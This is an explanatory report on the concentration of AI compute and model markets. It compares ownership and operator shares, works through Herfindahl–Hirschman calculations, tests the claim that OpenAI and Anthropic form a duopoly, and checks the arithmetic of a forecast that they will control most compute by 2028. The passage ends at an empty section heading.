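# Concentration of AI compute, the risk of a duopoly in knowledge work, and caps on any company's share

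## What compute is and why its ownership matters for competition

Compute is the computing power that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). It consists of specialised processors, the buildings that house them and the electricity that powers them. A few companies own most of it, and a small, partly overlapping group decides how it is used. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), Dylan Patel forecast that OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes its rival Claude, would control most of the usable compute by late 2028. One possible response is a compute cap, a legal limit on the share of compute that any one company may hold.

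### Training, inference and the chips they share

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that produces them. Chips process enormous amounts of text, code and other data and adjust the numbers to improve the model's output. Inference, or serving, is the computation that runs the finished model to answer requests. Every chatbot reply requires some computation, and a model that works alone for an hour on a piece of software uses much more.

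Developers also run experiments to find out what is worth training. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a typical leading developer spends about 50 per cent of its budget on research, 10 per cent on final training runs and 40 per cent on inference. By his account, the main training run for Anthropic's model Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, a small part of the company's capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training.

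All of this work uses the same stock of hardware. Semafor's *AWS massive multi-state AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* describes how Anthropic uses Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres. Most of the chips there perform inference, but Anthropic switches some to training in the evening and pauses those runs when daytime demand returns. A developer short of compute therefore has to choose between serving more customers now and building a better model for next year, while one with plenty can do both and shift capacity between them within a day.

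Supply responds slowly to demand. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines made only by the Dutch company ASML, with mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss. Patel expects output of roughly 100 such machines in 2030 unless suppliers expand faster than they now plan. Data centres also take time to build. At Project Rainier's Indiana site, the first seven buildings opened about 16 months after the land was cleared. The shortage has pushed up prices. By the time Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) appeared in May, the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 per cent that year.

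Analysts measure compute in chips, electrical power or calculations per second. Chips vary widely in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, each rated at almost two quadrillion low-precision calculations a second. Power figures are often easier to obtain. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, about what 1.5 million American homes use. But newer chips do more calculations per watt, so a company's share of the world's compute measured in gigawatts can differ a good deal from its share measured in calculations per second.

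### The four layers

Economists and lawyers usually describe the industry as a "stack" in which each layer depends on the one below. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, distinguishes four layers. Chips are at the bottom, and Nvidia is their best-known designer. Cloud companies such as Microsoft form the next layer, installing chips in data centres and renting out access to them. Model developers such as OpenAI are above them. Applications are at the top. These are products that people use for a particular job, such as the AI tools that the start-up Harvey sells to lawyers.

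A company in the top layer can build an application without training a model. It can pay a developer for access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, but it then depends on a developer that may sell a competing application. It can avoid that dependence by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, but it still needs compute, such as rented chips, to run the model.

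Few large companies stay in one layer. Google designs chips, rents out data centres, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and access to its models. Its start-up fund has also invested in Harvey, which uses OpenAI's models among others.

### Owner, operator and customer

The largest site of Project Rainier is near New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that in October 2026 the site held the equivalent of 818,000 H100s, drew just over a gigawatt for its computing equipment and had cost $39.3 billion. Amazon owns the chips. Anthropic, the operator, rents them and decides what they compute. An accounting firm that pays Anthropic to have Claude check a set of books is the customer. It buys the model's output and has no say over the hardware.

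The operator carries most of the risk that demand will fall, because its commitments to cloud providers are firmer than its customers' commitments to it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases when it published its share prospectus in October 2026, and that it owes much of that however little its customers buy. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

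Each role also brings a different power over competitors. An owner can decline to renew a lease, or keep the chips for itself. Anthropic told prospective investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, its main cloud suppliers, could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). All three are also its competitors, investors and customers. An operator that owns no chips can still withhold a model from a customer or serve it more slowly, and it can sign long leases that leave less capacity for rival developers. A customer can take its business elsewhere, but this gives it power only while there are good alternatives.

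Public debate conflates these roles, mostly by using the word "control" for both. Epoch AI has reported that five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's compute, while Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of it. Both can be right, because Epoch AI is counting owners and Patel is counting operators. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel spoke of most compute being "owned by two labs", then corrected himself to say it would be serving their demand. The distinction would matter in a statute, because a cap on ownership would restrain Amazon and Google but barely affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use.

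Some capacity is hard to assign even with the roles kept apart. Amazon sells access to Claude through its own cloud service, Bedrock, on its own chips. If the operator is whoever can redirect the hardware, much of that capacity may count as Amazon's, because Anthropic may be unable to move it to research. Epoch AI still counts it as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue. It treats OpenAI differently because Microsoft did not charge OpenAI for the compute used to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's customers. OpenAI also booked only a fifth of the revenue from that service before 2026, and has had no share since a new agreement in April. How this capacity is assigned can change an estimate of either developer's compute by 10 to 25 per cent.

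Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership credits rented compute to the cloud company that supplies it, so Google's total includes chips that Anthropic directs. It also includes chips that rank advertisements and chips that Google DeepMind uses to train Gemini. Of these, Google itself directs only the DeepMind chips towards frontier models.

Around the end of September 2026, Anthropic began signing agreements for what it calls Anthropic Direct, under which partners secure the land and power and run the buildings while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for five years. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion. The arrangement reduces Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies that compete with it, but Anthropic would still lease the equipment it operates.

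### The economic terms

A duopoly is a market in which two sellers make all or nearly all of the sales. Two companies could hold most of the world's compute without forming a duopoly, if others could still sell adequate models using the rest. Two sellers could also dominate one valuable service, such as automated programming, with a modest share of all compute.

A company has market power if it can profitably charge more, or offer worse service, than competition would allow. High profits alone do not prove market power, since a company may earn them for a time by having a better product.

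A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more. It tends to arise where the fixed cost of starting is large and the cost of each further sale is small, as with water mains. Ramzanali and Rajan note that some scholars see the same features in AI models. Anthropic, for example, spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion to serve paying customers, by Kahn's figures. A rival might have to spend much of that $9.7 billion again to build an equally good model. But every answer uses chip time, so costs keep rising with sales. A growing market may also have room for several companies that can each pay for their own research.

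Vertical integration means one company operates at several stages of production, as Google does in all four layers. It can lower costs, because the parts fit together and no outside supplier adds a margin. It also gives the company a reason to treat outsiders worse than its own divisions.

Acting on that reason is called foreclosure. The company weakens rivals by denying or degrading an input, or a route to customers, that they need. Windsurf, a start-up with a popular coding tool, relied on Anthropic's models until Anthropic cut off its access after reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up. Anthropic's executives said they did not want to help their chief competitor. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic also sold its own coding tool. Such a refusal is an inconvenience if the customer has a good substitute within reach, but it can decide which companies survive if the customer has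 none.

### From compute to knowledge work

Knowledge work is work that mainly produces information or judgement, such as legal advice, software, accounts, consulting and research. The larger question is whether two companies that lead in training and serving models could come to dominate the work that people do with them. For compute to lead to this, more of it would have to yield better or cheaper models, and those models would have to leave customers with few alternatives. The developers would then have to use that advantage to sell finished work, or to set terms that left other firms little of the profit.

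Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the early links are already strong, and that whoever controls access to computing power can determine whose models compete and which start-ups grow. Its evidence concerns cloud companies, so the argument applies to OpenAI and Anthropic only to the extent that they come to occupy the same position. Dwarkesh Patel gives a more direct reason for concern. By his figures, compute at the leading developers is growing four- to fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold. Together, these trends would let a developer run roughly ten times as many AI workers each year. He does not think the systems can do whole jobs yet, but if they could, much of the world's labour would be done inside a few companies. Dylan Patel replies that the users of the models, such as trading firms and advertisers,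 have kept most of the value so far, though he doubts that this will last.

A limit on each operator's share of compute could help keep rivals in the market, but it might not be enough. If no operator may hold more than 25 per cent, at least four must exist for all the compute to be in use. It is much less certain that the third and fourth could build models customers want, because money, skilled researchers and data matter too. A company at the cap also could not add chips, even if it were willing to pay more than anyone else for them. Supporters consider this the purpose of the rule, while critics consider it the main drawback because the highest bidder may have the best use for the chips.

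### A share cap is not a training threshold

Many existing and proposed AI rules mention compute, but for a different purpose than a share cap. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and places extra safety duties on its developer. This threshold applies to the cumulative compute used to train one model, which is a rough sign of how capable, and therefore how dangerous, the model might be. A share cap applies to the compute that one operator directs at a given time, as a fraction of all the compute in the stated area.

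The two measures identify different companies. A cluster of 5,000 H100s running at a third of its rated speed would pass the European threshold in about five weeks. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of some 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so a developer with a few thousandths of one per cent of that stock could cross the threshold in about a year. An operator with a third of the world's chips could stay below it indefinitely if it only served models that others had trained. A training threshold also does not become stricter as a company grows, because once a model has crossed it, the developer can add any amount of inference capacity without changing that model's status.

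Safety rules don't have to be based on training compute. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, a bill before the US Senate in 2026, would require providers of covered frontier models to give the National Security Agency access to them, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. That duty, too, applies to particular models, so a developer could meet it in full and still lease half the world's chips.

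## Measuring how concentrated AI compute and AI services are

Measured concentration depends heavily on the total used to calculate each company's share. Analysts must first choose a market, such as compute, access to models sold to businesses, or chatbots for consumers. To measure compute, they also need a unit (chips, megawatts or H100 equivalents) and an area, such as the world or the world outside China. They must also decide whether to credit each chip to its owner or its operator, and whether to count all compute on a given date or only what companies added during a year. Depending on these choices, the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic ranges from almost zero to nearly nine-tenths.

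### Owners and operators

The largest owners of AI compute are the hyperscalers, the very large cloud and data-centre companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google is well ahead of the others. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, roughly three-quarters of it in TPUs, the chips Google designs. Meta owned about a tenth.

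No public register of AI chips exists, so figures for who owns them are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with the sales that Nvidia and other suppliers report, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts a chip when the supplier records the sale, which can be months before the chip runs in a data centre. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China, and they include a significant minority of chips that Epoch AI cannot assign to individual owners.

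Measuring compute by who uses it gives quite different results. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. Two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, are divisions of larger companies, and SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The last column of the table shows each central estimate divided by 16 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI's reference figure for all the compute in operation at the time.

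| Developer | Compute used, H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share of world compute in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

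Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity, and Epoch AI got nearly the same result, 1.64 million, using the company's reported cloud spending instead. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. Still, two Amazon sites that probably serve Anthropic together held 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents, and Anthropic rents a good deal of compute elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither Google nor Meta discloses how it divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses.

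OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100 equivalents, or 15 per cent of the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold. But chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if the delay is three months and 12 million if it is six, which raises the two companies' share to 18 or 24 per cent. Among the five developers in the table, their share is 48 per cent. All four percentages come from the same two estimates, so a claim about "share of compute" is hard to interpret unless its author states the denominator.

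OpenAI's first place also depends on comparing it with only parts of Google and Meta. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The other half, about two million H100 equivalents, serves DeepMind and Google's own products and is more than OpenAI had. Meta has no cloud business, so it controlled the use of nearly all of the 2.3 million it owned, though much of that ranked posts and advertisements. If each company is treated as a single operator and every use of AI chips counts, OpenAI was probably third. This is the more natural way to count for a legal limit, because Google's management can move chips from advertising to Gemini whenever it likes.

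One contract can also shift the figures for compute in use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. SpaceXAI kept ownership. If the lease had been running at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI would have been using about half as much compute and Anthropic a quarter more.

### Units and new additions

The choice of unit matters most when companies use different kinds of chip. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about 74 per cent as much compute as OpenAI by electrical power and 68 per cent in H100 equivalents, but it had spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing over the year. Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the gap, including that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and that it relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's newest but do less computation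 per watt. A data centre also draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips alone, so comparing the power of one company's chips with that of another's data centres would give a ratio that is wrong by a factor of about two.

Simple chip counts can mislead even more. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia processors by owner or operator. This is a reasonable way to track Nvidia's customers, but about three-quarters of Google's compute is in TPUs, so Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, would look medium-sized. The index also excludes tenants whose chips it has already credited to the company running the cluster. This is a sensible way to avoid double counting, but it leaves out most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute.

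When companies grow as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic, their share of newly added compute shows a change in their position well before their share of the total stock does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 384,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and Anthropic had 209,000. The world's stock roughly tripled over the following year. By these figures, the two companies' share of all compute sold rose from about 9 to 15 per cent during 2025, and they took about 18 per cent of the compute added that year. The calculation is rough, partly because Epoch AI derived Anthropic's 2024 figure from spending and its 2025 figure from power.

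### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is calculated by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with 40 per cent of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 per cent each add 400 in total. A monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal firms score 5,000.

Shares for the business market come from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, an annual report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. They estimate that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models through APIs that year, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Those three alone give

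40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770.

Meta, Cohere, Mistral and smaller providers share the other 12 per cent. If one firm held all of it, that would add only 144 points, so the full index must lie between 2,770 and 2,914.

Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, and they presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if Google bought OpenAI, the index would rise by 2 × 27 × 21, or 1,134 points. The threshold applies to mergers, and a company that reaches a large share by winning customers breaks no rule by doing so, however high the index goes.

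Google owns a quarter of AI compute, which contributes 625 points to the index, and Meta owns a tenth, which contributes 100. Epoch AI's shares for the five hyperscalers put the index between about 1,150 and 1,750, depending on how the rest is divided among Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and smaller owners. On these figures, ownership of AI compute is less concentrated than the market for models.

Menlo invests in Anthropic, which is reason enough to check its estimate. The firm surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025, asked what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, weighted the answers by customer size and compared the results with public financial reports. The estimate covers only API access, on which businesses spent $12.5 billion that year, a third of their spending on generative AI. It excludes subscriptions such as ChatGPT Enterprise, which Menlo counts as applications.

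A survey published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, produced nearly the opposite result. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 per cent. Each survey favoured the company its publisher had invested in, but the samples also differed. Wang and colleagues questioned executives at 100 companies with at least $500 million each in revenue, and left out the coding start-ups that buy model access in bulk, often from Anthropic. Menlo's weighting included start-ups. Both surveys show a highly concentrated market, although they have different leaders. A 56 per cent share alone adds 3,136 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

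A market can also have a high index and rapid turnover at the top. Tully and colleagues put OpenAI at 50 per cent of business spending in 2023, Anthropic at 12 per cent and Google at 7 per cent. The squares of those shares sum to 2,693. Two years later the sum for the three companies was almost the same, although OpenAI had lost nearly half its share and Anthropic had overtaken it. The index is higher in the narrower market for programming, where Menlo puts Anthropic at 54 per cent and OpenAI at 21 per cent, and those two alone contribute 3,357.

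### Newer and more independent figures

Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* covers consumers as well as businesses worldwide. It puts Anthropic's share of language-model revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at 31.4 per cent, OpenAI's at 29.0, Google's at 12.1 and Microsoft's at 7.2, with several Chinese companies below them. The named firms' shares yield an HHI of about 2,075, which is lower than Menlo's figure but still above the American threshold. The HHI rises to about 2,600 if the five Chinese firms on the list are excluded as a rough way to estimate concentration outside China.

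Counterpoint's share for Anthropic may be too high. It implies revenue of $6.5 billion for the quarter, whereas Epoch AI reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion over those three months. If that growth was steady, Anthropic's revenue for the quarter would have been only about $4.4 billion. With that figure, OpenAI would be clearly in first place and the index would be about 1,900, which is still just high enough for the market to count as highly concentrated.

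The most recent business data come from Ramp, an American company that handles corporate payments. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8 per cent of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI. Because a business can pay more than one supplier, these rates are not market shares and can't be squared to measure concentration. Only 56.8 per cent of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28 per cent of all the businesses must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. The rates also give small customers the same weight as large ones, although 1 per cent of businesses supply 80 per cent of the two companies' revenue. The payments do show that Anthropic's lead among American businesses is slim and that many customers have not settled on one supplier. Wang and colleagues likewise found that 81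 per cent of the large companies they surveyed were using or testing at least three families of models.

Open-weight models, including most of the leading Chinese ones, are hard to track through revenue data because anyone with the hardware can run them without paying the developer. Ramp uses payments to model-serving platforms as a proxy for their use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that 6.4 per cent of businesses that spent money on AI in August 2026 used such platforms. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 96 per cent of the platforms' users in June also paid OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Because the platforms also offer closed models, Ramp thinks that open-weight use is probably lower than the 6.4 per cent figure. However, that figure would not include a company that runs downloaded models on its own machines.

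### Consumer chatbots

Consumers use a different set of companies. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives shares from the analytics firm Sensor Tower for the end of May 2026: 46.4 per cent for ChatGPT, 27.7 for Google's Gemini and 10.3 for Claude. Together they contribute 3,026 points to the HHI, more than the three leaders contribute in Menlo's business market, even though ChatGPT's share has fallen from more than half in January.

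Counterpoint Research describes a much less concentrated market. It reports 1.2 billion monthly users for Meta in April 2026, a billion each for OpenAI and Google, and more than 300 million each for the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba. The index for the named companies is about 1,630. The two sources probably disagree mostly because they count different products as chatbots. Sensor Tower's percentages imply a total of about 2.4 billion users, half of Counterpoint's, and subtracting its three leaders leaves far fewer than the 1.2 billion users Counterpoint reports for Meta. Both totals also count a person twice if they use two services, so neither source measures how many people depend on a single company.

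User numbers are a poor guide to revenue. In Counterpoint's data for the first quarter, Meta had about a quarter of the users but 1.4 per cent of the revenue. Anthropic had the most revenue, although its 65 million users were fewer than those of any other named company except Perplexity.

### Are OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly?

On 14 September 2026 David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science advisers, told Bloomberg that the AI industry was a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese news report of the interview, Sacks was arguing against a request by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies discuss slowing down together. *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarises his grounds for calling the industry a duopoly as the two companies' lead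 in market share, revenue growth and model capability.

Sacks had described the industry very differently a year earlier. In August 2025 he wrote of "5 major American companies vigorously competing on frontier models", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), though he added that this could change.

His later statement closely matches one measure, reported in The Information's spring 2026 article *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. That measure covers only start-ups, so it leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, the obvious candidates for third place. Measures that include them give Anthropic and OpenAI lower shares.

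| Market and date | OpenAI and Anthropic together | Largest other company |
|---|---|---|
| Model access sold to businesses, 2025 | 67% | Google, 21% |
| Worldwide revenue from language models, early 2026 | 60% | Google, 12% |
| Users of chatbots (Sensor Tower), May 2026 | 57% | Google, 28% |
| Users of language models (Counterpoint), early 2026 | about 25% | Meta, about 25% |
| Compute in use, end of 2025 | about 18% | Google DeepMind, about 10% |
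| Compute owned, end of 2025 | close to zero | Google, about 25% |

None of these markets is a duopoly, if the term means that two sellers make nearly all the sales. Programming comes closest, with the two leading companies at 75 per cent by Menlo's estimate. Two equal firms with a market to themselves would produce an HHI of 5,000, and none of the markets examined here is near that. Two companies do lead in sales to businesses, and no third company is near them in worldwide revenue. Compute was not a duopoly at the end of 2025, the latest date for which Epoch AI has published estimates.

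Google is the main reason the claim fails. It is the third-largest seller of models and the second-largest chatbot company, and it owns more AI compute than anyone else, some of which it rents to Anthropic. Revenue understates its position because many people use Gemini free inside other Google products. Microsoft matters too, although it often sells other developers' models. Wang and colleagues found that its Copilot products still led in office chat and programming at large companies, so a business may be buying from Microsoft rather than from OpenAI or Anthropic.

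Chinese developers weaken the claim less, at least by revenue. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese firms look far larger by number of users. Counterpoint's April figures for ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek add up to just over a billion monthly users, about as many as OpenAI had.

Sacks's point about revenue growth was weaker by the autumn than it had been in the spring. Among Ramp's customers, spending on OpenAI's models rose 2.1 per cent in October and spending on Anthropic's rose 0.5 per cent. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent in the same month, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that will put pressure on the leaders' prices. One good month from a small base is weak evidence for that forecast. But Anthropic's share of the business market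 rose from 12 to 40 per cent in two years, according to Menlo, so a small share today does not rule out a large one later.

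## Testing the forecast that two companies will hold most compute by 2028

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel forecast that they would control most of it by the end of 2028. He gave enough figures to test the forecast. On those figures, the two companies' share rises fast, but it passes half by the end of 2028 only if they take well over half of the compute added that year. Their published contracts and plans would give them much less than that.

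### The forecast and the bidding behind it

Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028, bringing the total to more than 200. He puts the two companies' share of new compute at 30 per cent to a third in 2026, 40 to 50 per cent in 2027 and 70 to 80 per cent in 2028.

He is surer of the 2027 figure, which he bases on contracts the companies have already signed, than of the 2028 figure. That figure came up after Dwarkesh Patel extended the recent trend, in which each company triples its compute every year, and arrived at more than 50 gigawatts apiece. Dylan Patel called this "a very aggressive goal" and wondered what would happen to the market if two buyers took so much. He had reason to hesitate, because tripling from a combined 12 gigawatts at the end of 2026 would mean adding 24 gigawatts in 2027 and 72 in 2028, slightly more than he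 expects the whole world to add that year.

In his account, the two companies' share rises because they can pay more for compute than anyone else. A megawatt of compute costs about $10–15 million a year to rent, and Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt. If the rent rose to $30 million, Anthropic would still have $20 million per megawatt left for its other costs. A firm that earns $18 million per megawatt makes a small profit at today's rent but would lose $12 million at the higher one.

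Such firms are easy to start. Patel says almost anyone with a rack of recent Nvidia chips can earn more than today's rent on them by downloading the Chinese open-weight model Kimi and selling access through OpenRouter, an online marketplace for models. The two companies therefore face plenty of competition for chips at $15 million per megawatt. Patel thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to take 70 per cent of the compute added in 2028.

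Outbidding can also reinforce itself. A company that takes in $50 for every $10 it spends on serving customers can spend the other $40 on research compute. If the research produces a better model, customers pay more for each hour of chip time, and the company can bid more for the next year's chips.

### How well the mechanism fits the evidence

SpaceX offers the clearest case of outbidding so far. It had built data centres for its own models, then found that it could earn more by renting some of the capacity to Anthropic. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Patel says that SpaceX has sold compute for $25 million and even $40 million per megawatt, enough to recover the cost of building it in about a year. Google was the buyer at $40 million. If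 Google can outbid others too, outbidding could leave three or more companies with most of the compute.

Auctions of finished capacity are also unusual. Most cloud companies need a signed customer before they can borrow the money to build, so they agree a price long before the chips arrive. Patel therefore expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. Meta and SpaceX are exceptions because their finances are strong enough to build without a signed customer and decide later whether to use the hardware or sell it.

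Anthropic's accounts partly support the figure of $50 million per megawatt. Kahn reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers, so it earned almost seven dollars for each dollar of that spending. But research uses more compute than serving customers does, and it brings in no revenue at first. Forlini reports that in the second quarter Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on all compute. If it paid about $13 million per megawatt, it earned about $27 million per megawatt across all the compute it operated.

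The lower figure better indicates how much Anthropic could bid for most of its supply. At $25 million per megawatt, Anthropic would spend nearly all its revenue on compute and have little left for salaries. The forecast depends on revenue per megawatt continuing to rise. Patel expects it to reach $70–80 million across the whole company by the end of 2027, provided Anthropic can keep releasing its best models.

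He also gives some evidence against the idea that more compute leads to better models. The leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100–200 megawatts each by his estimate, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. Yet he thinks their models are not far behind and that the difference in compute does not matter much now. He expects it to matter more once AI systems do much of the research.

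Restrictions on new models could also slow the loop. In August Patel complained that OpenAI was holding back its Astra model and that Anthropic had kept its best work private, which gave cheaper rivals time to catch up with what customers could buy. The restrictions had eased by late October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists Astra's strength among the reasons Anthropic had struggled over the summer. A gain by OpenAI at Anthropic's expense does not reduce their combined share, but it shows that neither company can count on its revenue per megawatt.

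### Working the arithmetic

Suppose that the two companies take a third of new compute in 2026, half in 2027 and three-quarters in 2028. In gigawatts, they add

(⅓ × 30) + (½ × 50) + (¾ × 70) = 10 + 25 + 52.5 = 87.5.

The world adds 150 over the same period, so their share of the new power is 58 per cent.

Newer chips do more work per watt, which raises the two companies' share because their largest purchases come last. If output per watt doubles every year, a gigawatt added in 2027 counts for two from 2026, and one added in 2028 counts for four. The companies then have 270 units of new output (10 + 50 + 210) out of 410 for the world (30 + 100 + 280), or 66 per cent.

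Output per watt may not double every year. Patel says that the newest chips do three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation, or roughly a doubling each year over two years. But by the ratings Epoch AI uses, Nvidia's GB200 does only about 1.8 times as many calculations per watt as the H100, which came out about two years earlier. At that rate, output per watt rises by a third a year, and the two companies' share of new output is 62 per cent. Rated speed is an imperfect measure, since a newer system may also use its chips more fully.

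The shares for each year also need checking. Patel says OpenAI started 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with less, and that both will finish the year above 5. If each finishes only just above 5, together they will have added between 6 and 7 gigawatts, a little over a fifth of the 30 added worldwide. Their share reaches 30 per cent only if both finish close to 6. For 2027, a share of half is the top of Patel's range.

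All these results leave out the compute that existed before 2026. Patel's total of more than 200 gigawatts at the end of 2028 implies that the world had at least 50 gigawatts when 2026 began. OpenAI and Anthropic had 3.3 of those gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's figures. Adding them to the 87.5 gigawatts gives the two companies about 91 out of 200, or 45 per cent. Their share of output falls less than their share of gigawatts, from 66 to 62 per cent, because old chips do less work.

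The table shows how the result changes with the companies' share of each year's additions. It assumes that total capacity is 200 gigawatts at the end of 2028, that new chips' output per watt doubles each year, and that chips added before 2026 do half as much per watt as those added in 2026.

| Share of additions in 2026, 2027 and 2028 | Power added, 2026–28 | Output added, 2026–28 | All power, end of 2028 | All output, end of 2028 |
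|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third, a half, three-quarters | 58% | 66% | 45% | 62% |
| 22%, 40%, 70% | 50% | 59% | 40% | 56% |
| A third, a half, a half | 47% | 49% | 37% | 46% |

Patel's forecast is about "usable flops", meaning calculations, so the last column is the fairest test. The forecast holds comfortably on his own numbers and narrowly on the cautious ones, but fails if the two companies' share of new compute stops rising at half. Under the first row's assumptions for 2026 and 2027, the two companies would need about 56 per cent of the 2028 additions to hold half of the world's output, and 88 per cent to hold half of its power.

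The starting stock of 50 gigawatts is doubtful. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would draw only about 21 gigawatts. Patel may be counting older chips, or the power that buildings use for cooling. Starting from 21 gigawatts instead of 50 raises the two companies' projected share of all power at the end of 2028 from 45 to 53 per cent.

In a simpler projection, Epoch AI assumes that the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples. Their share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Starting from the end of 2025, they would hold 47 per cent at the end of 2028 and more than half early in 2029. Epoch AI calls the projection naive, and the 20 per cent starting share is the top of its range of 15 to 20 per cent. The projection suggests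 that the companies could reach a majority about a year later than Patel expects, even if their recent growth continues.

### What the companies have signed for

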